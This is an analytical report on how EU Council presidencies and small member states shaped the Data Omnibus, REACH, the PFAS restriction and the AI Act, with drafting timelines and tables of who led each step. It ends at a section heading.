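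A spokesperson for the presidency replied that it was working "with determination" towards a deal that would cut burdens on business while fully upholding privacy and fundamental rights, but declined to comment on whether Ireland was an honest broker. Barry Colfer of the IIEA, a Dublin research institute, defended the government. He said that Ireland takes its eighth presidency seriously, and that its views on digital rules are "not unique" and reflect a division within the EU.

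The clause clearly serves Ireland's interest, but another chair might not have written anything different. Germany and other large states backed the idea informally, and several of the governments that stopped the Cypriot text in June wanted a more business-friendly law. Ireland may have had to restore the clause to win a majority. Between September and October, Ireland also moved the text slightly the other way by adding a reference to the right to object, which some governments had asked for. noyb says this is no real safeguard because people already have that right under the GDPR.

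On the other hand, a chair can often choose among several texts that would win a majority, as in the seven-state example. Spain, Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia all had objections that another presidency might have taken up, but Ireland made the choice closest to the interests of companies based there. Article 88bis would also strengthen Ireland's position after its term ends, because under the one-stop shop its regulator would be the first to judge whether Google's or Meta's AI training meets the conditions of legitimate interest.

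Ireland states its position openly in meetings it does not chair. In November 2026 António Costa, the European Council's president, proposed a 3% levy on digital services. The Irish Times' *EU digital levy would be bad for Ireland* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Micheál Martin, made his opposition clear in Brussels, while France supported the levy. The honest broker norm does not prevent this, since Martin took part as an ordinary member.

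### Who led at each step

The ePrivacy Regulation never reached a decision. In the other three files, different actors led at different steps.

| Step | GDPR | Child abuse regulation | Data Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the issue | Commission | Commission | Commission, after complaints from the D9+, Germany and industry |
| Setting the timetable | Successive presidencies, within a target that EU leaders loosened | Presidencies, under pressure from the expiry of the temporary rules | Germany and seven other states until June 2026, then Ireland; the Parliament since October |
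| Drafting the text | Commission; Ireland on companies' duties; Italy and Latvia on the one-stop shop, after the legal service's objection | Denmark for the Council; Ireland in the trilogues | Commission; Ireland on AI training; Germany and France on cookies |
| Deciding | Council and Parliament | Open | Open; Council position agreed against three votes |
| Carrying the rule abroad | Companies and foreign governments | Not yet law | Not yet law |

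## Case history: EU chemicals law

Sweden, a borderline small state, began pressing for stricter EU chemicals law five years before the Commission proposed one, and held the Council presidency during that time. The outcome was REACH, the 2006 regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. Broman (2008), in *Taking Advantage of Institutional Possibilities and Network Opportunities*, reconstructs the talks from documents and interviews. Much of her evidence came from Swedes, so EU documents are a useful check on it.

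### What REACH changed

Under the older law, a company had to test any substance first marketed after September 1981 before selling more than 10 kilograms of it a year. The 100,106 older substances were exempt, although they made up more than 99% of the volume sold. Public authorities had to assess the risks of these themselves. They could demand tests only after showing that a substance might be seriously dangerous, which was almost impossible without test results. By 2001 they had put about 140 substances on a priority list and finished assessing only a few, according to the European Commission's *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001).

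REACH covers old and new substances with one set of rules and makes companies supply the evidence.

1. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with an EU agency in Helsinki and submit data on its properties. Without this it may not sell the substance. From 10 tonnes it must also assess the risks in a safety report.
2. Authorities evaluate some of the files and can require further tests.
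3. For substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer, companies need authorisation for each use.
4. The EU can also restrict or ban a substance outright.

### Sweden's part in the review

When Sweden joined the EU in 1995, it had transition rules for chemicals, stricter chemicals laws than most members, and a specialised agency, the Chemicals Inspectorate (KemI). Large Swedish companies that buy chemicals for their products, such as IKEA, H&M and Electrolux, supported the national approach. The government's Chemicals Policy Committee wrote targets mainly for Swedish companies but also offered them as a model for the EU.

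At an informal meeting of EU environment ministers in Chester, England, in April 1998, Sweden presented a paper co-sponsored by Denmark, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom that called for a new chemicals policy. Austria, which had not co-sponsored the paper, chaired the Council that December, when ministers welcomed the Commission's review of the existing law. In June 1999, under Germany's presidency, the Council adopted conclusions on a future strategy, and the Commission drew on them.

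EU documents confirm this sequence but do not single out Sweden. The Commission traced its review to "increasing concern" and the Chester debate. Two of the EU's largest states also backed the paper from the start, so the review was not a victory of small states over large ones.

The evidence for Swedish influence on the content is better. Experts from KemI sat in the Commission's working groups, and a Swede, Eva Hellsten, headed the chemicals unit in its environment department. According to Broman, the Commission's White Paper of February 2001 (a policy plan that precedes a legal proposal) resembled Swedish law. But the United States and Canada had also started programmes to collect missing safety data. The Dutch were preparing a strategy from 1999, according to the Clingendael Institute (2008), so the Commission could have found some of the same ideas elsewhere.

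Margot Wallström, the Swedish environment commissioner, took office in 1999, after the review had begun. She championed the reform, but her nationality does not explain her support, since the enterprise commissioner, Erkki Liikanen, came from Finland, another Nordic country, and was questioning the plans by the end of 2000.

Sweden's presidency began in January 2001, and the environment minister, Kjell Larsson, made chemicals control one of its main aims, as edie's *Sweden proposes strict EU-wide chemicals controls* reported. Per Bergman, a lawyer who had worked on chemicals at KemI, chaired the working party. In June the Council adopted conclusions that went further than the White Paper did on substitution, the replacement of dangerous chemicals with safer ones. The Parliament then voted 242 to 169 for a similar position drafted by the Swedish Green Inger Schörling.

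A negotiator told Broman, "We had disarmed the Industrial Ministers." Sweden had used its term as chair to strengthen a plan, but there was no legal text yet, and Council conclusions did not oblige any government to vote for one later. Sweden would not chair the Council again until 2009.

### The campaign against the proposal

The Commission published a draft for online comment in May 2003 and received more than 6,000 replies. The formal proposal in October left out polymers (the long-chain molecules in plastics) and a general "duty of care" for companies, and reduced the duties for chemicals sold in small volumes. The Commission estimated that the changes cut the cost to industry from €12.6 billion to €2.3 billion over 11 years.

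Industry first estimated that REACH would cost €20–30 billion. A study by the consultancy Arthur D. Little for German industry became the best-known warning of economic damage, but Germany's Federal Environment Agency said in February 2003 that nobody could validate the study's figures. A later study for the Nordic Council of Ministers put the direct cost at €3.5 billion over 11 years, or 0.06% of the industry's annual sales. The Commission estimated that REACH could save 4,500 lives a year.

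In September 2003 Tony Blair, Jacques Chirac and Gerhard Schröder wrote to the Commission's president that the planned law threatened European competitiveness. Britain and Germany had co-sponsored the Chester paper. Germany had changed government since then, but Britain had not, and Broman attributes their shift more to the worsening economy and to lobbying. The letter came between the draft and the formal proposal, so it may have contributed to the cuts, but its effect is hard to isolate because industry was asking for many of the same changes.

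Italy, which held the presidency at the time, moved the file from the environment ministers to the ministers for competitiveness. This gave control to the industry ministers whom Sweden thought it had neutralized. Britain, France and Germany supported the move. No government formally opposed it, but Denmark protested by sending its environment minister to the competitiveness meetings.

Sweden adapted slowly. Its officials kept their old contacts in the Commission and the Parliament, but many of the people who now had influence were sceptical of the reform. KemI's experts supplied technical arguments that few politicians could follow. In 2004 Swedish officials toured other capitals but lacked the staff to approach most of the countries that had just joined the EU. They could not assemble a blocking minority, and they came to regard Denmark as their only reliable ally. Officials and members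 of the Parliament told Broman that the Swedish prime minister had not shown that the reform mattered to him.

### Two presidencies, one deal

Britain had worked on a compromise with companies and campaigners for about two years before it took over the Council presidency in July 2005. It circulated a text in September and set up several expert groups to settle the details. Governments reached a political agreement on 13 December, four weeks after the Parliament voted on its position.

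Finland took over the last stage in July 2006. It asked governments one by one what was the least they would accept, then took part in six trilogues. At the final one, the Parliament's rapporteur, the Italian socialist Guido Sacconi, walked out. The next day Finland presented the ambassadors with a new text of about 100 pages. Members of the Parliament told Broman that Sacconi had known the text was coming. Finland won over Poland, among others, by referring to what had happened in the trilogue, where the other governments had not been present. Bargaining theory attributes this kind of informational advantage to a chair.

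Time pressure also helped Finland. Without a deal, the proposal would have gone to conciliation, a further round of talks that most governments wanted to avoid. The Parliament approved the compromise on 13 December 2006 by 529 votes to 98, and the Council adopted the law five days later.

Sweden also regained influence over the drafting through Finland. Both governments cared about substitution, and KemI wrote some of the proposals on it that Finland later presented as its own. Under the final law, a company that asks to keep using a dangerous substance must submit a plan to replace it if its own analysis finds a suitable alternative. The law also excludes the most persistent substances, which build up in the body, from an easier route to authorisation that requires a company only to show that it has the risk under control.

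These gains are the clearest sign of Swedish influence on the wording after 2001, and Sweden obtained them while another country held the Council presidency. But some of the pressure for them came from the Parliament, which wanted stricter rules on substitution than Sweden's allies in the Council or Finland's compromise could deliver. Parltrack, a database of EU legislation, records that Sweden, Denmark and Luxembourg still attached a joint declaration on authorisation when the Council adopted the law.

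### What happened to the low-volume testing duty

The Commission counted about 30,000 older substances on sale in volumes above one tonne a year, of which some 20,000 sold between one and 10 tonnes. The duties for this lower-volume group changed at almost every stage.

| Stage | What a company had to supply for an older substance at 1–10 tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Law before REACH | No systematic test data |
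| White Paper, February 2001 | Data on physical properties, toxicity and environmental effects, generally from tests without animals |
| Commission's draft, May 2003 | Basic data and a safety report |
| Commission's proposal, October 2003 | Less data and no safety report |
| Council agreement, December 2005, and final law | Full basic data only if the substance meets criteria that signal concern; otherwise physical and chemical data and whatever else the company already has |

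Chris Davies, the Liberals' negotiator in the Parliament, said that more than 17,000 chemicals sold in very small quantities would escape rigorous examination. That is about 85% of the low-volume group, if his figure and the Commission's cover the same substances. The original aim was to find out how toxic each of these chemicals was. Under the final law, companies often have to test a chemical's toxicity only if existing information already gives cause for concern, which is a milder form of the old problem.

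The Commission's White Paper had already made a concession by proposing to raise the threshold for a standard set of tests on newer substances from one tonne, the level in the old law, to 10 tonnes. Some of the loosening therefore came before the industry campaign, when Swedish influence was strongest.

Britain wrote the Council's version of the clause. When ministers discussed it in October 2005, the British chair concluded that there was "broad support for a targeted approach" to low-volume chemicals "as proposed by the Presidency", according to the European Parliament's *Registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals (REACH); European Chemicals Agency*. Some delegations preferred another approach. The European Parliament's summary of the Council's 2006 position sets out the resulting rule.

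Although a large state held the chair when the Council weakened the law, another chair might have produced a similar clause, because the Parliament had moved the same way. UNICE, the employers' federation, noted in *REACH* (2005) that both institutions had limited the data duties for low-volume substances according to risk. In Agence Europe's *Council's political agreement on REACH welcomed by industry*, the Greens called the Council's agreement "merry Xmas for the chemical industry", but they also blamed the Parliament for most of the agreement's bad ideas. Sweden made substitution its priority in the last stage of the talks.

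### Forever chemicals

REACH lets a national authority formally propose a restriction without waiting for the Commission, a power that national governments lack in ordinary EU lawmaking. In January 2023 the authorities of Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden used this power to propose restricting PFAS, a group of about 10,000 synthetic chemicals. Norway is not an EU member but applies REACH through the European Economic Area. Four of the five countries are small or mid-sized, but they again had the backing of a large one, Germany.

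Manufacturers use PFAS in products from rainwear to medical devices because the chemicals repel water and grease and withstand heat. They break down so slowly that people call them "forever chemicals", and studies link exposure to cancer and reduced fertility. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) found that the EU had been among the first to act against harmful PFAS but still left many unregulated. The five authorities proposed to treat all PFAS as one group, so that companies could not replace a banned PFAS with a similar one.

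The authorities gathered evidence for more than a year before they announced the plan in July 2021, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* (2026). Two committees of the European Chemicals Agency then examined the proposal. The risk committee adopted its opinion in March 2026 (ChemLinked's *ECHA Risk Assessment Committee Adopts Opinion on Universal PFAS Restriction*, 2026). It favours a full ban on scientific grounds, while the committee on social and economic effects prefers a ban with exceptions for particular uses (Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase*). The committee on social and economic effects adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026.

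The five countries have therefore won the agency's support for a broad restriction, but it is not yet law. The Commission must now draft the legal text, which is expected in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026). The text then goes to the member states, and then to the Parliament and the Council for scrutiny, according to Arnold & Porter's *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH* (2026). Lobbying over the exceptions can continue at each stage. The rotating presidency has had almost no part in the process so far.

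By contrast, governments that want to revise REACH still depend on the Commission. In December 2024 Sweden put the revision on the environment ministers' agenda with support from Denmark, Finland and Luxembourg (Agence Europe, *Several Member States insist on urgent need to revise REACH regulation*). Ten months later the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told ministers that she had no timetable for a proposal (Agence Europe, *Member States call on European Commission to review REACH regulation*). Roswall is also Swedish, so having a compatriot in that post was not enough to get Sweden a proposal on time.

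### What carries over to AI

A small country could use much of Sweden's method on AI. Sweden had rules that worked at home and officials who could explain them while the Commission was still deciding what to propose. The companies that helped Sweden bought chemicals, and many small states have more companies that buy AI systems than develop them. Those buyers could have a similar interest in making developers disclose what they know about their models.

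The method is slow, however. More than eight years passed between the Chester meeting and the final law, whereas the 2026 amendments to the AI Act took seven months. A country that starts preparing a year before its presidency would be late by Swedish standards. Sweden's later troubles also suggest that early contacts are less useful if they leave out likely opponents.

The scientific basis of REACH is harder to transfer to AI. Toxicologists had standard tests before REACH existed, and regulators in the EU, the United States, Japan and Australia accepted results from the same methods. The Commission could estimate the cost of the basic tests, at about €85,000 per substance. Lawmakers could therefore require companies to prove safety by running the tests listed in the law. AI regulators have no comparable set of tests that they all accept.

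A chemical also keeps the same properties whoever sells it, so a test result remains useful for years. Safety data for AI go out of date sooner, because a developer can change a model's behaviour with an update, and the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. A small national agency would therefore have to keep testing to retain the kind of expertise that gave KemI its influence.

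### Who led at each step

| Step | REACH | PFAS restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the issue | Sweden, with Denmark, the Netherlands, Germany and Britain | Authorities of Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden |
| Setting the timetable | Commission until 2003; then the presidencies, chiefly Italy, Britain and Finland | The agency's committees; now the Commission |
| Drafting the text | Commission, with Swedish and other national experts; Britain on low-volume chemicals; Finland, using some Swedish texts, on substitution | The five authorities; the Commission will write the legal text |
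| Deciding | Council and Parliament | Open |
| Carrying the rule abroad | Companies, and foreign governments that copied parts of it | Not yet law |

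## Comparing drafts: the EU AI Act from 2021 to 2024

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI went back and forth between drafts, whereas the duty to test low-volume chemicals in the REACH talks mostly weakened as it passed from one author to the next. General-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no rules for it. Governments then excluded it from the law, included it again and put off the details. In December 2023 they agreed with the Parliament on binding duties backed by fines.

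Each presidency sent its compromise texts to all the governments, and many of these texts are now public. Comparing them can show to within weeks when the wording changed, which rules out later events as causes, but it doesn't show who wanted the change. A presidency drafts from other governments' comments, so words that first appear in its text may have come from another government, the Commission or a company.

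### From no rules to postponed rules

In its 2021 proposal, the Commission sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. The proposal had no rule for a model that can rank job applicants, translate and write code, because such a model has no single purpose.

| Date | Author of the text | Rules for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission | None |
| November 2021 | Slovenia | No duties, unless someone gives the system a regulated purpose |
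| May 2022 | France | Most high-risk requirements, if the system may end up in a high-risk use |
| September–December 2022 | Czechia | Some high-risk requirements, once the Commission has decided how to apply them |
| June 2023 | Parliament | Duties on the underlying models |
| November 2023 | Spain | Light duties on all models, heavier ones on the most powerful |
| December 2023 | Trilogue | The same two levels, with a lower threshold for the heavier duties |
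| January–May 2024 | Belgium | No change of substance |

Slovenia was the first to add general-purpose AI to the text, and it did so to exclude it from the law. In October 2021 it asked governments for written comments on the first 29 articles. Eighteen replied, according to the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021), and Slovenia used their comments for a partial redraft at the end of November. Under its new Article 52a, a company that gave a general-purpose system a regulated purpose would become its legal "provider" and take on the duties. Merely placing such a system on the market "should not, as such, trigger any of the requirements or obligations" of the Act, according to the explanatory recital, which the European think tank Open Future published in *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). Slovenia's stated reason was that the original developer may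 have little influence over what its customers build. The rule benefited developers, though Slovenia had no large one of its own.

France replaced this approach less than six months later. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), dated 13 May, deletes Article 52a and adds a definition of general-purpose AI and duties for developers whose systems might end up in a high-risk use. These developers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, write technical documentation, give users instructions and make their systems accurate and secure. They must also assess their own compliance and keep the documents for ten years. France left out two of the requirements for high-risk systems, automatic logging and human oversight.

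The French rules exempted developers that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions, as long as they did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse. They also exempted small and medium-sized companies, so the duties fell mainly on large developers, most of them American. The official reason, given in the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2022), was to divide responsibilities fairly between those who build general-purpose systems and those who use them in high-risk products.

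Czechia kept France's chapter on general-purpose AI but removed its immediate effect. The Council of the EU's *Presidency options paper for the policy orientation debate* (2022), which Czechia wrote just before its term, listed four main open issues, and general-purpose AI was not among them. Bertuzzi, who covered the talks for the news site Euractiv, took the paper as a sign of continuity with France. In late September, however, Czechia rewrote the central article so that the high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly. The Commission would instead adapt them in an implementing act, a later decision that fills in the details of a law under the supervision of national experts. According to the Council's press release of 6 December 2022, the Commission would first have to consult and study the likely effects. Ministers unanimously adopted this version that day as part of their general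 approach.

### ChatGPT and the order of events

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before ministers adopted the general approach. The drafts show that the release did not influence the Council's rules. As Open Future noted, ministers adopted the provisions on general-purpose AI unchanged from the Czech text of late September. Governments had already been redrafting them for almost a year when that text appeared.

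The Parliament voted on its position six and a half months after ChatGPT's release. The Council had regulated finished systems that might end up in high-risk uses, but the Parliament put its duties on foundation models, which are large models that others adapt. It also wrote those duties into the law instead of leaving them to the Commission. The timing fits the common view that ChatGPT hardened the Parliament's position, but the Council's drafts are not enough to confirm it.

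Sweden held the Council presidency while the Parliament settled its position. The Council had already finished its text on general-purpose AI, and negotiations could not start until the Parliament voted on 14 June 2023. The first trilogue took place that day, 16 days before Sweden's term ended. This timing was coincidental and would have left a country of any size with little to do as president.

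### The last ten days

Spain took over the Council presidency in July 2023 and held three rounds of trilogues by the end of October. These settled how to classify high-risk systems but left general-purpose AI unresolved. On 28 November, Spain sent the ambassadors a merged text in the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). The final trilogue opened on 6 December. A draft dated that day, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), differed from the November text in several ways.

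| Issue | Spain's text, 28 November | Trilogue draft, 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Models presumed to have the highest capabilities | Training took more than 10^26 operations | Training took more than 10^25 operations |
| Standardised evaluation of the model | All general-purpose models | Only models with systemic risk |
| Adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | Not among the duties | Models with systemic risk |
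| Models with openly published weights | No exemption yet | Exempt from most duties, unless they pose systemic risk |
| Later changes to the threshold | Implementing acts, with more say for governments | Delegated acts, as the Parliament preferred |

"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The threshold is a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model that took 3 × 10^25 operations would fall below Spain's threshold but above the one in the trilogue draft. Over eight days, the duties became lighter for ordinary models and heavier for the most powerful ones.

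The presidency's notes help show who wanted some of these changes. The Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024) places the final threshold of 10^25 between the Parliament's original figure and the Council's. In its November note, Spain had asked ambassadors whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models. A presidency usually asks such questions about the other side's demands, so the exemption probably came from the Parliament. But it also suited Mistral, a French start-up that had released its first model openly in September 2023.

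The 6 December draft marks its changes against a "Commission compromise proposal v2". The Commission had therefore written at least part of the text the negotiators were editing, as Bonnamy found it had done on another contested law. Crediting Spain, as chair, with every word of the November text would overstate its role.

The draft also contains a recital listing systemic risks, including help with making biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and loss of control over a model that does not follow human intentions. Much of the list closely follows a code of conduct that the G7 had published five weeks earlier, and the recital itself refers to "international approaches". Some of the Act's language on the most serious risks therefore came from outside the EU rather than from a Council presidency.

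After the deal, Belgium's presidency could change little in the text. Negotiators spent January 2024 matching the recitals to the articles, and Belgium then asked the ambassadors to endorse the package as it stood. Under the final rules, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, protect the models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents.

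### The objection of France, Germany and Italy

Shortly before the last trilogue, France, Germany and Italy tried to remove binding duties on foundation models. *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters story published by the Inquirer, quotes their joint paper as supporting "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Euractiv (2023) reported that the three governments also wanted no sanctions to apply at first.

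The threat was serious because the three governments needed only one more to block the law. All three had voted for the general approach a year earlier, though it had left the details of the duties for later.

Nine days after the first reports, Spain's text described the duties it imposed as "very limited" and relied on codes of practice. The resemblance to the joint paper is partly superficial. The three governments proposed a code in place of legal duties, whereas the Act makes the duties binding and treats following a code as one way to prove compliance. A provider that doesn't follow the code must show by other means that it complies.

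The three states gained more on enforcement. The Commission cannot fine providers of general-purpose models in the first year after the rules start to apply, and models already on the market got two extra years to comply. Their paper may have contributed to these outcomes, but the codes could also have come from the Commission's earlier versions or from the G7, and any new regime might have had a grace period.

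France had changed its position since its own presidency. In May 2022 it drafted duties for general-purpose AI that exempted smaller companies. In November 2023 it opposed such duties. Mistral, a French AI company, had been founded earlier that year, and Cédric O, who was France's digital minister when it drafted the 2022 text, was now an adviser to the company. Both positions are consistent with protecting French industry, first from rules written for large foreign firms and then from rules that could reach a domestic one. The change could also reflect France's different roles, since as chair in 2022 it may have written what most governments wanted, while in 2023 it spoke for itself.

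Haziyev's master's thesis, *Negotiating the EU AI Act* (2025), attributes the Act's tiered structure partly to disputes between France and Germany over general-purpose AI. It relies on legislative texts, national strategies and public statements. The explanation fits the last stage of negotiations poorly, since France and Germany were then on the same side, opposing the Parliament. The thesis compares only the two largest member states, so it cannot show what Slovenia or Czechia contributed.

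### Lobbying

Industry associations mostly wanted no rules on general-purpose AI. A week after the Council adopted its general approach, the German digital association Bitkom wrote in *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022) that including general-purpose AI "undermines the risk-based approach". The employers' federation BusinessEurope made the same objection. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, a German developer of foundation models, lobbied their governments in 2023, shortly before the joint paper.

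Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had sent EU officials a paper in September 2022, the month Czechia postponed the duties, arguing that its GPT-3 model was not in itself high-risk. The US government also sent an informal note, *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022), which argued mainly that developers often cannot see how customers use their systems. Making every developer manage the risks of high-risk uses would therefore be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible".

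The American note became public in October, after Czechia had changed the text, but it describes that change as still to come. Officials may therefore have written it earlier or made the same case in person. The dates fit either account: the Americans persuaded the Czech presidency, or the presidency reached the same view from governments' comments before the note arrived. Only people who were involved could settle this, and none of the drafts names an American author.

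Safety groups wanted stronger rules. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, campaigned for duties on general-purpose AI and followed the talks in a newsletter. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #19* (2022) covered the general approach. In late November 2023, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government to warn against dropping foundation models from the law.

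In the final text, safety groups got binding duties, evaluations and adversarial testing for the most powerful models, while industry got light duties for other models, an open-source exemption and a slow start to enforcement. Both sides could claim success, which is a reason to discount such claims. The Parliament and the governments that had supported France's text in 2022 also had their own reasons for wanting duties.

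### The definition of AI and the high-risk list

Two other parts of the Act help check this history because governments' written comments on them survive alongside the drafts. Both parts concerned how much the law would cover.

The Commission defined AI broadly, with a list of techniques that it could later extend. Slovenia narrowed the definition to systems that work out how to reach human-set goals by "learning, reasoning or modelling". In June 2022 Czechia reported that many governments still found it too broad. Its options paper offered them four choices: the Commission's version, the current version, machine learning plus "knowledge-based approaches", or machine learning alone. In July Czechia proposed the third, as Agence Europe reported in *Artificial intelligence, Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers*. This was a mild form of proposal-making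 power, because governments stated their preferences on a list that Czechia had written, and none of the options went beyond the Commission's proposal.

In the final deal, negotiators replaced the Czech definition with one close to the OECD's. But a recital kept one idea from the Czech drafts, that software that only follows rules "defined solely by natural persons" is not AI. Ireland had warned in the Council of the EU's *IE comments on 1st part of 3rd compromise proposal* (2022) that companies could exploit this wording. Ireland gave the example of a decision tree, a program that learns a series of questions from data. A person can write down the resulting rules and present them as human work. The US government, by contrast, wanted an even narrower definition.

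The Commission's proposal classified every AI system with a purpose on its high-risk list as high-risk. Slovenia added digital infrastructure and environmental protection to the list and removed crime analytics. Czechia then added a filter that made a listed system high-risk only if its output was "not purely accessory" to a decision and could lead to a significant risk.

Estonia and Finland objected to the wording of the Czech filter in October 2022 for opposite reasons. Estonia warned in the Council of the EU's *MEMBER STATE comments on first part of third compromise proposal on AIA* that systems that merely advise a human had caused some of the worst violations of rights so far. It also warned that companies might escape the law by writing contracts that call a system "accessory". Finland worried in the Council of the EU's *FI comments on 1st part of 3rd compromise proposal* (2022) that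 the filter would not exempt enough systems.

Both governments proposed restructuring the sentence. Estonia wanted listed systems to be high-risk "unless" their output was purely accessory, so that the exemption would read as a limited exception. The general approach used this construction two months later. This is the closest match in these records between a small state's comment and the Council's text, and Estonia obtained it without holding the chair. According to a Council of the EU (2022) note on its fourth draft, Czechia had also asked governments which points they "felt most strongly about" and spoken to them individually, so others may have made the same suggestion.

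Estonia preferred an explicit list of exempt uses. The final Act has a similar short list of conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task, in a clause that exempts systems without a "significant risk of harm" (*Art. 6 AI Act Classification rules for high-risk AI systems*). Finland had asked for Commission guidelines in place of implementing acts, and the final Act also provides for guidelines. But negotiators agreed on the list and the guidelines in trilogues a year after the comments, and the Parliament had also asked for guidelines. The similarities show that the two small states had workable ideas early, but not that anyone took the ideas from them.

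### Who led at each step

| Step | General-purpose AI | Definition of AI and high-risk list |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the issue | Slovenia in the Council; the Parliament on the underlying models | Commission; then governments that wanted a narrower scope |
| Setting the timetable | Czechia until the general approach; the Parliament until June 2023; then Spain | The same |
| Drafting the text | Slovenia, France and Czechia in turn; then Spain, the Commission and the Parliament | Commission and Czechia, probably with Estonian wording on the filter; the OECD's definition in the final deal |
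| Deciding | Council and Parliament | Council and Parliament |
| Carrying the rule abroad | Companies and foreign governments | Companies and foreign governments, though the EU itself took its definition from the OECD |

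## Council records: Cyprus and the 2026 amendments to the AI Act

Seven countries chaired the Council while it negotiated the original AI Act, so its wording is hard to trace to any one of them. The 2026 amendments are easier to trace because Cyprus wrote every Council draft of the compromise. It explained its changes in a note with each draft, and 21 governments commented in writing on the second draft (Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An outsider can therefore compare what governments asked for with what Cyprus wrote next.

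Cyprus is not among those 21 governments. It promised in its work programme to "prioritise regulatory simplification", as Agence Europe reported, but that does not reveal a position on any disputed clause. The records show whose requests Cyprus accepted, but not whether it was also pursuing its own preferences.

### The August deadline

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. The Commission therefore proposed a postponement, which had to become law before that date.

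Denmark held the Council presidency when the proposal arrived. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (2025), a discussion paper for a meeting on 15 December, Denmark urged governments to move "as fast as possible" and offered them several ways to set the new dates. It wanted their answers to guide Cyprus's first draft. Cyprus circulated its own paper on 18 December, two weeks before its term began, according to the Council of the EU's *Note by the incoming Cyprus Presidency on the proposal on Omnibus VII* (2025).

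| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the amendments |
| 30 January 2026 | Governments discuss Cyprus's first draft |
| 18 February | Second draft |
| 9 March | Third draft |
| 13 March | Ambassadors agree the Council's negotiating mandate |
| 26 March | First trilogue |
| 28 April | Second trilogue ends without a deal |
| 7 May | Deal at the third trilogue |
| 29 June | Council adopts the law |
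| 27 July | Law enters into force |

The Commission wanted the duties to apply six or 12 months after it had decided that standards and guidance were ready, and at the latest on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cyprus's first draft removed the Commission's decision and made the two latest dates fixed, as the presidency explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026). Many governments wanted fixed dates but disagreed on which. Germany asked for 12 extra months for both groups, which would have started the stand-alone duties in August 2027. Austria preferred to keep the original start and delay only the fines. Cyprus kept the two dates through every draft, and they are now law. The dates came from the Commission, but fixing them ruled out the earlier start its version had allowed.

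### The ban on sexual deepfakes

From late December 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, generated millions of sexual images of people without their consent, according to the news site The Record. Spain proposed a ban in January. Stieffatre reported in *France and Spain want to amend AI Act to explicitly ban AI* that Spain and France then submitted similar wording in their comments on Cyprus's first draft. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Momentum builds for EU AI Act to ban sexualized deep fakes*, listed Ireland and Slovenia as supporters too, but warned of legal limits on adding new prohibitions to this package.

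The second draft had no ban. Spain replied, "The proposal remains in place. Red line." Belgium supported the aim but did not want it to delay the amendments, and was waiting for an analysis by the Council's lawyers. Finland opposed new prohibitions because they could push adoption closer to August. The third draft, dated 5 March, also omitted the ban. Stieffatre concluded in *EU27 refines position in third draft proposal on revision of AI Act* that Cyprus appeared to have turned the request down.

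Less than a week later the ban was in the final draft. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI that generates sexual deepfakes* reported that Germany and Slovakia now supported it. Their support could have mattered in a vote, because Spain, France, Germany and Slovakia hold about 46% of the EU's population, enough to block a mandate, while Spain, France, Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia hold only about 30%, which is too little. However, only Spain had called the ban a red line, and there is no evidence that the other three threatened to vote against a text without it.

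Two other explanations fit the same dates. Members of the Parliament backed a similar ban that week, so the Council would have faced the demand in the trilogues anyway. The Council's lawyers may also have resolved the legal doubts. MLex's *Common position on AI Act changes endorsed by EU countries* (2026) reports that ambassadors approved the mandate on 13 March, while officials still had to add a last-minute exception letting police generate synthetic abuse material to infiltrate paedophile networks.

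The wording changed during the negotiations. France wanted to ban systems "designed to" produce such material, which might have let the maker of a general chatbot argue that its product had a different purpose. Spain's text covered systems with that effect but required a likelihood of significant harm. Under the version negotiators had by the end of April, a company may not market a system whose purpose is to produce this material. It also may not market a system that foreseeably produces the material without major technical changes, unless the company has taken reasonable measures to prevent this. A user breaks the law only by using a system to make such material.

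La Moncloa's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026), the Spanish government's account, describes the ban as Spain's proposal, supported by France. The records support this account of the idea's origin, but not of all the wording. Cyprus chaired the talks that produced the ban, but its first three drafts did not include it.

### The AI Office's powers

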